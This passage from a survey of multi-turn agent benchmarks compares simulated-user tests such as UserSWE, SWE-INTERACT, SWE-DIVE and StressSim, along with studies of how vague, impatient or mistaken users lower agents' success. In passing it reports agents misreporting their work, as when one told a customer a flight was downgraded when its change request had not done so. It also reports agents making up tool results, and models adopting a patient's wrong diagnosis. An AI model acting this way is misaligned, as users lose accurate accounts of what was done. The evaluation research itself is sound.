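| Wrong | "Timezone is fine, it is the template." | Insists until a test, a reproduction or the code proves otherwise | 1.46% | 0.24% |

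The percentages come from 13,530 sessions in which developers used a commercial coding assistant and the code changed. A language model assigned the labels. Over half of the developers began with a clear symptom and no theory, and mistaken theories were rare.

The manner of speaking also changes during a session. Of the sessions that spent at least five turns on one issue, only 2.81% had a clear symptom and a correct theory for five turns running. Wu, Luo and colleagues therefore draw a whole sequence of personas for each task in advance. If $p_1$ is the opening persona, the later ones follow

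$$p_{t+1} \sim M_{p_1}(p_t, \cdot),$$

where $M_{p_1}$ is a table of how often one persona followed another in sessions that opened with $p_1$. Every agent gets the same sequence.

During the test, the user chooses which fact to give by a fixed order of priority. It answers a direct question first. Otherwise, it reports the most serious failure a user could see, then a missing part of the main behaviour, then a rare case. In one task, the user complains that a generated date can't be saved as JSON, a common text format for data, and suggests an option that returns text. The agent adds the option, but with a fixed date format. The tests still fail, and the user says the format has to be selectable. Once the agent allows this, the user points out that calls using an argument named `pattern` still don't work. The agent's third version passes. An agent that had checked how the rest of the code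 handles dates might have added `pattern` at once, making the user's last two messages unnecessary.

The model that judges the test results also writes the user's next message, so details of the tests can get into that message. A reviewer from a different model family reads the verdict and the message and can rewrite them. It rewrote one or both on 40.9% of turns, though many of these rewrites changed the evidence for the verdict rather than what the user said.

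### SWE-DIVE: a user with an editor

Brehme and colleagues give their simulated user a role, the original task and the reference solution. At the start of a conversation, the simulated user writes a list of subtasks and a first message containing one of them. A second language model, the validator, checks whether the list covers the whole task without adding anything irrelevant. It also checks whether the message fits the task, the list and the role, and whether the agent could act on it.

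If either fails, the validator gives a reason and the user tries again. Once the validator approves the message, the agent receives it and does the work. The user then sees the agent's reply and code changes, and either writes another message or ends the conversation with "done". The number of turns is also limited.

These checks should catch a simulated user that forgets its role or wanders off the task, but a message can pass all of them and still be a mistake. The vague question that led the agent to ruin its correct astropy fix was on topic and suited the role, so the validator let it through. The validator in these runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was also an older and smaller model than the simulated user, Gemini 3.6 Flash, and was probably less capable.

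### How much each test fixes in advance

The table runs roughly from the most fixed test to the least.

| Test | First message | What the user can reveal later | Order | Wording of later messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | Fixed | Nothing | None | None |
| Fixed script | Fixed | The scripted messages | Fixed | Fixed |
| SWE-Together | Fixed | Requests from the recorded session | Fixed, but the timing depends on the agent | Open |
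| UserSWE | Fixed | A frozen pool of facts | Depends on the agent, under a priority rule | Open, in a preset sequence of personas |
| SWE-INTERACT | Open | Anything in the task description | Open, one requirement at a time | Open, in one persona |
| SWE-DIVE | Open | Anything in the task or the reference solution | Open, guided by a list the user writes | Open, in one role, if the validator agrees |

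The order of SWE-Together and UserSWE is debatable, because only SWE-Together fixes the sequence of requests, but UserSWE fixes the user's manner at every turn. SWE-DIVE comes last because its user makes a new plan for each conversation, although the validator limits that freedom somewhat.

A freer user can respond to more of what an agent does, but two agents are then less likely to face the same task. Suppose agents $A$ and $B$ bring out the user messages $u_A$ and $u_B$, and let $s(A, u)$ be the score of agent $A$ when it receives the messages $u$. The difference between their scores is

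$$s(A,u_A) - s(B,u_B) = \big[s(A,u_A) - s(A,u_B)\big] + \big[s(A,u_B) - s(B,u_B)\big].$$

The first bracket is what $A$ gains or loses by receiving the messages meant for it instead of those meant for $B$. The second compares the agents on identical messages. Nobody can measure the two cleanly, because finding $s(A,u_B)$ means sending $A$ the messages meant for $B$, which brings back the fixed script.

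Some of the first bracket belongs in the score. If $A$ gets most of the work right at once, the user has less to correct, as a real developer would. But the user may also forget to tell $B$ about a requirement, or happen to give $A$ three facts in one message, and neither is evidence about the agents. Repeated runs will average out such accidents, but they won't remove the effect of a habit of the model that plays the user. With GPT-5.5 as the agent in SWE-INTERACT, runs had about seven exchanges when Claude Opus 4.7 played the user and about thirteen when GPT-5.5 did, on the same tasks with the same instructions. Opus tended to give several requirements at once.

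Freezing the facts reduces this variation but doesn't eliminate it. In UserSWE, an agent that runs a test to disprove the user's wrong theory will face a more reasonable user afterward than an agent that only argues. That seems right, since a real developer would react in much the same way. But if an agent asks a sensible question nobody foresaw, the user can draw only on the frozen pool of facts, so the agent may learn no more than it would have from a script.

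## What changes when requirements arrive over several turns

An agent that learns its requirements over several turns has to start work before it knows them all, and each new requirement applies to something it has already built.

When requirements arrive over several turns, a model may guess an answer before it has all the facts and then build on the guess, even if it might easily have solved the problem from a single prompt. Suppose Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. If a model is told about the melting last, it has probably already answered "three hours", and it may try to repair that answer instead of starting again. It might calculate that 24 snowballs melt in three hours and that Jay needs another 1.2 hours to replace them, for a total of 4.2 hours. That is wrong because snowballs keep melting while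 he replaces the lost ones.

An agent with a larger task has more ways to fail. It may forget a requirement from an early turn, break something that worked while adding something else, or submit its work before the user has finished giving requirements.

### Splitting one instruction into several messages

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, used the snowball problem as one of about 600 instructions from single-prompt benchmarks. They covered six tasks: writing Python functions, querying databases, calling functions, arithmetic, captioning tables, and summarising documents with citations. A language model split each instruction into small pieces that make sense separately, and the researchers checked and edited the pieces. The first piece gives the overall aim ("How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?"), and the others can come in any order.

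In the three main conditions, the model received the original instruction, all the pieces at once as a bulleted list, or one piece per turn. In four of the tasks, GPT-4o-mini played the user, chose the piece that best fitted the conversation and reworded it. The conversation ended when the model answered correctly or the pieces ran out. The model could therefore make several attempts, whereas a single prompt allowed only one.

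Fifteen models went through each instruction ten times in each condition, for a total of over 200,000 conversations. With the pieces in one list, they scored 95.1% as well as with the original instruction, so the rewording did little harm. With one piece per turn, they scored 39% lower on average. GPT-4.1, one of the best models at the time, is typical:

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces at once | One piece per turn |
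|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Function calls | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Arithmetic | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The first four rows are success rates, and the last two are quality scores out of 100.

In a smaller test with 31 instructions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did worse when the instruction was split into two pieces, and splitting it further made little difference. But neither model did worse at translating a German document when it arrived two sentences at a time. Most sentences could be translated without the others, whereas in the snowball problem, learning that the snowballs melt changes the whole answer.

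### Best runs and ordinary runs

A lower average can mean that a model can no longer solve some tasks, or that it solves them less consistently. To separate the two, Laban and Hayashi looked at how the ten scores for each instruction were spread. If $P_{90}$ and $P_{10}$ are the 90th and 10th percentiles of those scores, then

$$\text{aptitude} = P_{90}, \qquad \text{unreliability} = P_{90} - P_{10}.$$

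Aptitude, which is roughly how well a model does in its best runs, fell by 16% on average when the original instruction was split over several turns, while unreliability rose by 112%. On the same split instruction, a good run scored about 50 points more than a bad one. Laban and Hayashi conclude that models mainly lose reliability in conversation.

In pass-or-fail tasks, however, this result follows partly from the definitions of aptitude and unreliability. If a model solves an instruction in anything from two to eight of its ten runs, both scores are 100. A model whose chance of success dropped from 95% to 50% on every instruction would keep almost all of its aptitude, though few users would consider it as capable as before. The result does show that the model could complete many of the tasks it failed, since it often succeeded in another conversation with the same pieces of the instruction.

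Lowering the temperature to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 with the original instruction. When the instruction was split across turns, unreliability stayed at about 30, even with the simulated user also at temperature 0. A small difference in an early reply can lead to a different conversation.

### Early answers and their consequences

In the coding and arithmetic tasks, models scored 30.9 on average when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when they first did so in the last fifth. This is only a correlation, and the problems that models answer early may differ in kind from those they answer late.

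Another condition gives better evidence that the earlier conversation does harm. After giving the last piece, the user repeated all of them in one final message. GPT-4o then scored 76.6% on the four pass-or-fail tasks, up from 59.1% without the repetition but below the 90.9% it scored when it received the same list with no earlier conversation. The final message contained everything the model needed, so the remaining 14-point gap must come from the earlier conversation.

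Answers also got longer as conversations went on. Final answers were 20% to 300% longer than answers to a single prompt, and even the correct programs were 27% longer, probably because they still contained code based on earlier guesses. In the summary task, where new documents arrived at each turn, models neglected the middle of the conversation. After eight turns, 20% of their citations were to documents from the last turn and only 8% to documents from the second or third.

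Li and colleagues replayed finished conversations with neutral text in place of the model's replies. They also tried replacing one reply at a time in 237 conversations where a model had done clearly worse than with the full instruction. In 63.7% of these, at least one replacement raised the score, although most replacements changed nothing. Each conversation had about six replies to try, so some of these improvements will be due to chance.

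### Newer models and a dispute about the cause

Most of the models in Laban and Hayashi's experiment are now old. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) repeated the four pass-or-fail tasks with newer models and put the pieces in a logical order. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking's average fell from 94.7% with the full instruction to 60.8% with the pieces, and GPT-5.2's fell from 92.7% to 48.5%. (GPT-5.2's four scores with the full instruction average 91.1%, which makes the drop only slightly smaller.) Li and colleagues' tests included even newer models. In about a third of the pairings of a model with an instruction (977 of 2,989), the model did clearly worse with the pieces. The loss varied a lot by task and model, and the models that did best with the full instruction weren't always the ones that lost the least.

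Liu and colleagues blame the conversation more than the model. The simulated user supplies the next fact without objecting to a wrong assumption, so the model can reasonably take its guess as accepted. A real person who heard "three hours" might well say it sounded too short. Their remedy is to have a second model rewrite the conversation as one complete request, which raised GPT-5.2's score to 72.6% and DeepSeek's to 81.9%. A memory system that stored the user's facts raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6% to 56.5%, so forgetting is probably not the main problem in these short tasks.

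They also argue that neither larger models nor better training can close the gap, because the conversation leaves out information about what the user wants. That can't be right for this benchmark, because the user has supplied every piece of information by the last turn, and models do well when they see the same pieces in a list.

Training seems to reduce the loss in performance. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, found losses of up to 65% and substantially reduced them by training models to keep a short running memory. The training used only arithmetic problems, yet the models also improved on harder mathematics and on questions about long documents. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes the loss as "largely closeable" after training five models on their own single-prompt behaviour. It tested only about 100 instructions per task,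 and some of the models were small, such as Llama-3.1-8B. Still, if a fairly modest change in training removes most of the loss, a figure measured on one generation of models may not hold for the next.

### SWE-INTERACT: the same coding tasks both ways

The models in these experiments only wrote answers. Raghavendra and colleagues made a similar comparison with coding agents in SWE-INTERACT, where the simulated user inspects the code and asks for one change at a time. They picked 25 tasks with complex, layered requirements from each of three benchmarks (SWE-bench Pro, SWE Atlas and DeepSWE). Each agent did all 75 tasks once from the original single prompt, once with Claude Opus 4.7 as the simulated user, and once with GPT 5.5 as the simulated user. The same verifier scored both conditions.

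| Agent | Single prompt (95% interval) | Simulated user (95% interval) | Change in points | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 50.7% (39.6 to 61.7) | 26.7% (20.2 to 34.3) | −24.0 | 47% |
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0% (37.1 to 59.1) | 24.7% (18.5 to 32.1) | −23.3 | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% (20.2 to 40.4) | 17.3% (12.1 to 24.2) | −12.0 | 41% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% (16.9 to 36.2) | 14.7% (9.9 to 21.2) | −10.7 | 42% |
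| Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% (13.6 to 31.9) | 18.8% (13.2 to 25.7) | −2.5 | 12% |

Raghavendra and colleagues give intervals only for the simulated user. The intervals for the single prompt come from applying the same formula to its 75 runs. They are wide because each agent attempted each task only once, but the drops for Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 are still too large to be due to chance. The drops for Gemini and Kimi are borderline, and Sonnet's could easily be due to chance.

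The agents also took 1.7 to 3.9 times as many steps to get these lower scores, and the average cost of a run with Opus 4.8 rose from $5.09 to $11.80.

Most of the agents found out what the user wanted. Raghavendra and colleagues had a language model compare each saved version of the code with a list of the task's goals. By the end, Opus 4.8, GPT 5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 had addressed over 90% of the goals on average, but only about a fifth to a quarter of their runs passed the verifier. These figures can differ because a solution can address every goal and still get one wrong.

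### How the coding agents failed

GPT 5.5 then labelled the causes of 287 failed runs, with as many labels per run as it thought applied.

| Cause | Share of labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical bug | About a third | The agent added a counter for bytes sent, but it stayed at zero |
| Forgotten requirement | About a third | The agent let users promote one consumer of a message queue over another, but didn't notify the demoted one as the user had required |
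| Misunderstanding or bad assumption | About 14% | The agent treated a group of errors as a single error |
| Requirement the user never mentioned | About 12% | The default list of permitted hosts in the web-address check |
| Broken earlier work | The rest, under a tenth | The agent made a setting fall back to the right default, then undid this in a later revision |

These labels can't explain the drop by themselves, because Raghavendra and colleagues didn't audit the single-prompt failures in the same way. Agents also write bugs when they get the whole task at once, and about half of Opus 4.8's single-prompt runs failed. Forgotten requirements and broken earlier work more plausibly result from a long conversation, but an agent can also overlook a line in a long prompt.

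The unmentioned requirements are a fault in the test, but too small a fault to explain the drop. If they were the only cause of 12% of Opus 4.8's failures, its success rate without them would have been about 35%, still far below 50.7%. The agent may also be at fault in some of these cases, since a user can't mention the remaining requirements to an agent that submits as early as Kimi K2.6 did.

### What else differed between the two conditions

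The gradual arrival of requirements may not explain the whole drop, because several other things changed at the same time. The simulated user restated the requirements in its own words and could lose an exact name that the tests depended on. Laban and Hayashi checked for this by giving models the reworded pieces all at once, but SWE-INTERACT has no such check. Its agents also had an extra tool for messaging the user, and had to save a plan, commit every revision and add a patch of tests at the end.

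One of the paper's comparisons suggests that timing explains only a small part of the drop. The neutral user, which had no rules for holding requirements back, tended to state most of them early. Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 both solved 29.3% of the tasks with this user, compared with 22.7% and 25.3% respectively in the matching runs with the usual user. If gradual release were the main cause, getting most requirements early should have brought both agents back to near 50%. They gained only four to seven points, and even that may be noise with 75 runs per condition.

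Spreading the requirements over more turns didn't obviously hurt. Opus 4.8 solved 30.7% of the tasks when GPT 5.5 played the usual simulated user and 22.7% when Opus 4.7 did, even though GPT 5.5 gave out the requirements more slowly. But GPT 5.5 also reviewed the work more carefully, which may have outweighed any harm from the extra turns.

So SWE-INTERACT gives good evidence that strong agents do worse in this kind of session, but much weaker evidence about why.

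### Corrections as a second measure

A success rate doesn't show how much help the agent needed. In SWE-Together, Wu and colleagues also counted the simulated user's corrections. This user stays silent unless the agent gives it a reason to speak. A message that says the work is wrong counts as 1, and a hint or sceptical question counts as 0.2. Seven models each attempted 109 tasks twice.

| Model | Success rate | Tasks solved in both runs | Corrections per run |
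|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 52% | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 48% | 1.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 46% | 1.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 42% | 1.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 35% | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 29% | 1.76 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 26% | 2.17 |

Across the seven models, the correlation between success and corrections is −0.92. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that stronger agents need less steering. That is probably true, but the two measures aren't independent, because the user corrects the agent when its work is wrong. An agent that makes more mistakes will both fail more and be corrected more.

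The success rates are also somewhat low for reasons unrelated to the agents. A run succeeds if a language model scores the final code at 0.85 or higher on a checklist, and only 78% of the solutions from the original sessions reach that score. About a third of the goals those solutions missed concern how the agent should behave, such as explaining a change to the user, and no code can satisfy them. SWE-Together has no single-prompt version of its tasks, so its results can't show whether the conversation made them harder.

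### When conversation raises the score

Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, found a large effect in the opposite direction. Their agent helps people choose start times for ten schools in San Francisco. Each school can start at one of three times, so there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ possible schedules. A language model plays a parent, a principal or an official, with a private score for any schedule $s$:

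$$U(s) = w_1 f_1(s) + w_2 f_2(s) + w_3 f_3(s).$$

Here $f_1$ rates the start time of the user's own school, $f_2$ is 1 if not too many students start at once, and $f_3$ is 1 if the average change from current times is small enough. The weights $w_i$ measure how much the user cares about each. The agent succeeds if it finds a schedule with the highest possible score.

With 436 simulated users, an agent running on GPT-4.1 succeeded 16.7% of the time when it had to answer a single message, and 26.3% when the researchers told the users to share everything at the start. When it could converse with them, it succeeded 65.1% of the time, after an average of 6.5 turns. A user might ask for a later start and complain about crowding only after seeing a schedule that caused it.

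The comparison gives conversation an advantage, however. The user has a tool that shows whether a proposed schedule is the best possible, and the conversation stops if it is. Otherwise, the best schedule found at any point counts. The agent with a single message gets only one attempt. It would be fairer to let that agent make six or seven proposals and score the best one.

Even the users who were supposed to share everything kept to their assigned way of speaking and never gave the formula. Vague users did worse in this condition than precise ones (19.3% against 33.5%). An agent given the formula could presumably pass it to its optimisation software and find the best schedule nearly every time. Drossman and colleagues therefore measured how well conversation makes up for an incomplete request, while Raghavendra and colleagues compared conversation with a complete request, so both results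 can be right.

Conversation could also make a coding task easier by splitting it into subtasks, as Brehme and colleagues point out. They chose weaker models for SWE-DIVE partly for this reason. In their pilot, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted 11 tasks from a single prompt and with each of three kinds of simulated user. It solved three tasks from the single prompt and four, four and three with the users. But it broke previously passing tests in four or five tasks with each user, and in only two with the single prompt.

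With 11 tasks and one run of each, none of these differences means much. The individual results also suggest another explanation for the gains. On one Django task, the agent passed none of the 23 target tests when given the original prompt, but all 23 after a single message from the vague user. There was no further conversation, so splitting the requirements over several turns can't have helped. The agent may have been lucky, or the user, who had seen the reference solution, may have described the problem better than the original prompt.

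### A comparison that would isolate the cause

To separate the effect of gradual arrival from the effect of a responsive user, a study needs three conditions: a full prompt, the same facts on a fixed schedule, and a simulated user who decides what to reveal in response to the agent. If the success rates are $F$, $S$ and $R$, then

$$F - R = (F - S) + (S - R).$$

The first bracket is the loss from getting the facts gradually. The second is the further loss from having a user who responds, which is negative if the user's responses help.

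The agent should have the same tools and instructions in all three conditions, and the full prompt should consist of the scheduled messages joined together, so that the wording stays the same. Every fact has to arrive before the agent can submit. The schedule could copy the order and timing of a responsive conversation with another run of the same agent, but it can contain only messages that make sense whatever the agent has done, such as "the export should also work for CSV files". A scripted correction like "you changed the wrong file" might not match what the agent did, so the value of corrections is counted in the second bracket.

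Several studies have part of this design:

| Study | Full prompt | Fixed schedule | Responsive user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laban and Hayashi | Yes, in two wordings | In two of six tasks | Partly: chooses the next fact but never objects |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | Nearly: facts in a fixed order | No |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | Nearly: recorded messages, mostly with altered replies | Partly, as in Laban and Hayashi |
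| Raghavendra and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Brehme and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Drossman and colleagues | No, only an incomplete request | No | Yes |

Laban and Hayashi come closest to testing gradual arrival on its own. In their caption and summary tasks, no language model played the user, so the messages didn't depend on the replies. Averaged over the models they tested, caption scores fell from 35.5 to 24.2 and summary scores from 21.9 to 14.0. Each fell by about a third, close to the 39% loss across all six tasks, so gradual arrival can evidently lower scores considerably even without a responsive user. However, these tasks involved writing text, and results with the neutral user in SWE-INTERACT suggest that timing matters less for coding agents.

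None of these studies ran all three conditions on an agent with tools. At SWE-INTERACT's prices, running all three once with Opus 4.8 on all 75 tasks would cost roughly $2,200, assuming a run on a fixed schedule costs as much as one with the simulated user. Measuring the two brackets with any precision would take several repetitions.

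## How vague, mistaken and difficult users change the agent's behaviour

Two customers can want the same exchange and know the same order number, and yet one asks for it plainly while the other grumbles, changes the subject or blames the wrong thing. To measure what this does to an agent, a tester keeps the goal, the facts and the verifier the same and changes only the persona. If $s(p)$ is the agent's success rate with persona $p$, the cost of a difficult persona $d$ compared with a clear and cooperative one $c$ is

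$$s(c) - s(d).$$

If the difficult persona also leaves things out, this difference covers the missing information as well as the manner.

### Vague and unfinished messages

In *ECom-Bench* (2025), a test of customer service for online shops, a GPT-4o agent attempted 20 tasks with eight simulated users, one for each combination of calm or angry, patient or impatient, and clear or vague. It succeeded in 58.3% of single runs with the calm, patient, clear user and 40.0% with the angry, impatient, vague one. Averaged over the other traits, vagueness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, impatience by about 6 and anger by between 2 and 3.

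The researchers used only twenty tasks and picked ones where the persona mattered, so the effects are probably smaller on ordinary tasks. But the order of the effects makes sense, because an angry customer can still give the agent everything it needs, while a vague one doesn't.

*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested a simulated user who writes incomplete messages like "Book train, 2" or hits send too early, as in "I want to res". The user sends the missing part later, so the agent eventually receives every fact. In MultiWOZ, a set of travel-booking tasks, the agent has to look up how its tools work, and it called them with nonexistent parameters more often when messages were unfinished. This mistake practically vanished in τ-bench, which puts the tool documentation in the agent's prompt.

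### Digression, impatience and impossible requests

Shim and colleagues built three other difficult users. The table shows success rates averaged over five models, which attempted 89 MultiWOZ tasks and 157 τ-bench tasks four times with each user.

| User | Typical mistake by the agent | MultiWOZ | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | | 61.0% | 29.7% |
| Asks for things the tools can't do | Looks up the same documentation again and again, or makes up a tool's result | 54.1% | 26.7% |
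| Digresses | Never gets round to the main task | 46.6% | 22.7% |
| Gets impatient | Apologises at length | 55.1% | 26.8% |
| Sends unfinished messages | Makes up tool parameters (MultiWOZ) | 49.5% | 27.8% |

Digression did the most harm. A digressing user adds a remark about its own interests to a request and complains if the agent ignores it. Agents in these conversations more often failed to book anything or to make a required tool call.

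The impatient user gets angry when the agent reports a failure, or when the agent has all the facts and still hasn't finished. The models apologised much more to this user. Each apology uses one of the agent's 30 allowed steps and delays the work, which can make the user angry again. Part of the loss in performance therefore comes from the step limit. Shim and colleagues found that 30 steps were enough to finish the tasks with every kind of user, but the weakest model, GPT-4.1-nano, often ran out.

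GPT-4.1-mini handled most user behaviours well when they occurred alone. Its τ-bench success rate was 45.5% with the cooperative user and 45.1% with the impatient one. With a user who both digressed and sent unfinished messages, it fell to 34.6%.

A small model fine-tuned only on conversations with cooperative users completed 91.6% of MultiWOZ tasks with such users, but 61.2% with the user who asked for impossible things. Adding conversations with difficult users to the training data raised the second figure to 85.7% without lowering the first, so the model evidently did worse partly because it was unfamiliar with difficult users.

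He, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents*, found much larger effects with a different kind of simulated user. They suspected that a prompt is a poor way to make a model impatient, and in their tests the trait faded over the conversation in 94.3% of cases. They therefore changed the model's internal activations directly. From four pairs of responses that differed in impatience, they computed an average difference $P$, and while the user model wrote its messages they added a multiple of it to the activations $h$ at one layer:

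$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha P.$$

They did the same for confusion, scepticism and incoherence, then tested agents with the resulting users on an extended version of τ-bench. On the retail tasks, GPT-5's success rate fell by a relative 63% with the impatient user and 23% with the sceptical one, while GLM-4.5's fell by less than 3% with either. The paper's abstract gives an average loss of 4% to 20%, but the averages by model and domain in its table range from 2% to 40%.

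In one task, a customer called Omar Davis wants to downgrade all his business-class flights to economy. The agent, Kimi K2, succeeded with the ordinary simulated user. The sceptical user asked why it should give details, then provided its user ID but balked at listing the reservations. The agent later mistakenly sent a change request that still had the cabin as business, and said the flight was now in economy. The user then ended the conversation, though a real customer might have stayed to ask about the other flights.

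He and colleagues also had the steered model reword the fixed scripts of the Berkeley leaderboard. GPT-4o's success rate fell by 56% and Kimi K2's by 66%. These drops are suspiciously large for a change of tone. The steered model has only 8 billion parameters and may well have lost details that the tool calls needed.

### Wrong theories and changes of mind

When a user offers a theory about the cause of a problem, the agent may believe it. Marozzo and Liò (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Investigator*, use the example of a water pump that sometimes won't start but runs normally once it does. The owner might blame the pressure switch. But if the motor hums during a failed start, it is probably getting power, so the cause is more likely to be something like a worn capacitor than the switch. An agent that accepts the owner's theory has no reason to ask whether the motor hums.

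*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of a mistaken user on medical diagnosis. Nine models each read a case description and listed the five most likely diagnoses. A simulated patient then insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without adding any symptoms, so the models should not have changed their answers.

The models adopted the patient's diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when that diagnosis was close to the correct one. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna adopted fewer of these close diagnoses, at 10.7% and 15.7% respectively. Gemma 3 27B accepted a made-up disease half the time.

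Even when one control patient expressed only mild doubt and suggested no diagnosis, the models changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations. Some of these changes may have been improvements, because the first diagnosis was often wrong in the harder of the two sets of cases. On the easier set, though, every model's accuracy fell by 11 to 32 points after a patient pushed a close but wrong diagnosis.

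These models had no tools, and Manoranjan and colleagues switched their reasoning modes off. A coding agent can run the program to check whether the user is right. Developers also rarely offer wrong theories, as the sessions behind UserSWE showed.

There is less evidence on users who change their minds, because changing the request can easily change the task. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains simulated users to show 13 behaviours seen in real conversations, such as gradually changing their requirements and refusing to answer clarifying questions. It rewards them for staying consistent with the task, for example by withholding only facts they actually have. *AgentWorld* (2026) builds its users from personality scores and adjustable traits such as patience. Neither design isolates the effect of a change of mind.

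### UserSWE: always clear against realistically uneven

Wu and colleagues' UserSWE is the closest thing to a controlled test for coding agents. Four agents attempted the same 50 tasks twice, once with a user who described the symptom clearly and had the right idea about its cause at every turn, and once with a user whose persona shifted from turn to turn, as it does in real sessions. The score runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for solving a task in fewer turns.

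| Agent | Score, clear user | Score, shifting user | Change | Turns, clear user | Turns, shifting user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.688 | 0.668 | −0.020 | 2.27 | 2.50 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 0.656 | 0.580 | −0.076 | 2.54 | 2.92 |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash | 0.628 | 0.562 | −0.066 | 2.58 | 2.88 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.428 | 0.470 | +0.042 | 3.46 | 3.25 |

Three agents did worse with the shifting user and took longer, while Kimi-K3 improved on both counts. Wu and colleagues conclude that an idealised user makes a test too easy and inflates some agents' results more than others'.

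That is plausible, but the numbers only weakly support it. On all 72 UserSWE tasks, the 95% interval around a single agent's score extends about 0.08 to 0.09 either way. The comparison uses only 50 of those tasks, which adds noise, although using the same tasks in both conditions removes some. A change of 0.02 or 0.04 is well within the noise, and even a change of 0.076 may be within it. If the persona made no difference, three or more of the four agents would still do worse about 31% of the time.

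The two users differ in the information they give as well as in manner, because the clear one keeps pointing the agent towards the cause. A better baseline would have been a user who describes a clear symptom but has no theory of its cause, which is how real sessions most often open.

Users who stay clear and correct are rare. In only 0.72% of the 13,530 sessions did the user stay clear and correct for five turns in a row on one issue, and in 0.24% for eight. These shares are low partly because most sessions don't spend five turns on one issue. Among those that do, the five-turn share is 2.81%, as given earlier, which is a fairer figure but still very small.

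A second comparison uses all eleven agents that Wu and colleagues tested. The user's first message describes the symptom precisely in 55 tasks and gives only a vague impression of it in 17. Ten agents scored lower on the vague tasks, and the average drop across all eleven was 0.14. Claude Fable 5.1 had the largest drop (0.268, with a standard error of 0.123), while DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash scored 0.088 higher on the vague tasks. However, the two groups contain different tasks, so the 17 vague ones may be harder for reasons other than the user's wording.

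### SWE-INTERACT: neutral against exacting

Raghavendra and colleagues tested five agents on all 75 SWE-INTERACT tasks with both their terse, exacting user and the neutral one, which has no rules for withholding requirements. Each table cell gives the neutral user's result first.

| Agent | Success rate | Tasks solved | Agent steps | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 29.3% → 25.3% | 22 → 19 | 265 → 340 | 3.7 → 7.0 |
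| Opus 4.8 | 29.3% → 22.7% | 22 → 17 | 109 → 161 | 3.6 → 6.9 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 25.3% → 20.0% | 19 → 15 | 114 → 156 | 4.0 → 7.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 17.3% → 14.7% | 13 → 11 | 149 → 202 | 3.3 → 6.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 13.3% → 14.7% | 10 → 11 | 165 → 145 | 2.4 → 3.0 |

The exacting user made the conversations longer. For every agent except Kimi, the number of exchanges nearly doubled and the number of steps rose by 28% to 49%.

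The differences in success, however, don't exceed noise. The largest is Opus 4.8's 6.7 points, or five tasks. Even if only five tasks changed outcome and all five got worse, which would be the strongest evidence for a real effect, chance would produce a split that lopsided, in one direction or the other, about 6% of the time. In practice some tasks will have flipped each way, which makes the evidence weaker. The difference is also within noise when the agents are pooled. They solved 86 of 375 attempts with the neutral user and 73 of 375 with the exacting one.

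### Searching for a difficult user

The personas described so far come from people's ideas about what is difficult. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) instead presents a system, StressSim, that automatically searches for difficult behaviour for each agent and task. It splits the simulated user into three parts. A tracker records which of the user's aims the agent has met, a planner decides what to do next, and a generator turns the plan into a message.

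Only the planner's instructions change. The program tries several versions, keeps those that gave the agent most trouble, and has a language model rewrite them after looking at the transcripts. It uses about 20 conversations per task. A version's score is

$$R = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} S_j - \beta(1 - C),$$

where $S_j$ is 1 if the agent completed part $j$ of the task and $C$ is 1 if the conversation was valid. For that, the user must state or confirm every fact the agent needs, and must also be natural, consistent, not too repetitive, willing to let the task progress and genuinely after its goal. With $\beta = 5$, an invalid conversation always scores worse than a valid one, so the search gains nothing by making the user withhold a vital fact for good.

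The τ-bench shop results cover 50 tasks, with five valid conversations each. Pass^4 is the chance that four runs of a task all succeed.

| Agent | Single runs, ordinary user | Single runs, StressSim | Pass^4, ordinary user | Pass^4, StressSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8% | 24.0% | 7.6% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 55.2% | 27.2% | 32.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 58.8% | 38.4% | 32.0% | 10.0% |
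| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.0% | 33.2% | 29.6% | 11.2% |

Sharma and colleagues report that pass^4 fell by an average of 70% across the shop, the airline and MultiWOZ. Pass^4 is a harsh measure here because, with five runs, a single failure cuts a task's score from 1 to 0.2, and two failures cut it to zero. Success in single runs still fell considerably, from 55% to 43% on average.

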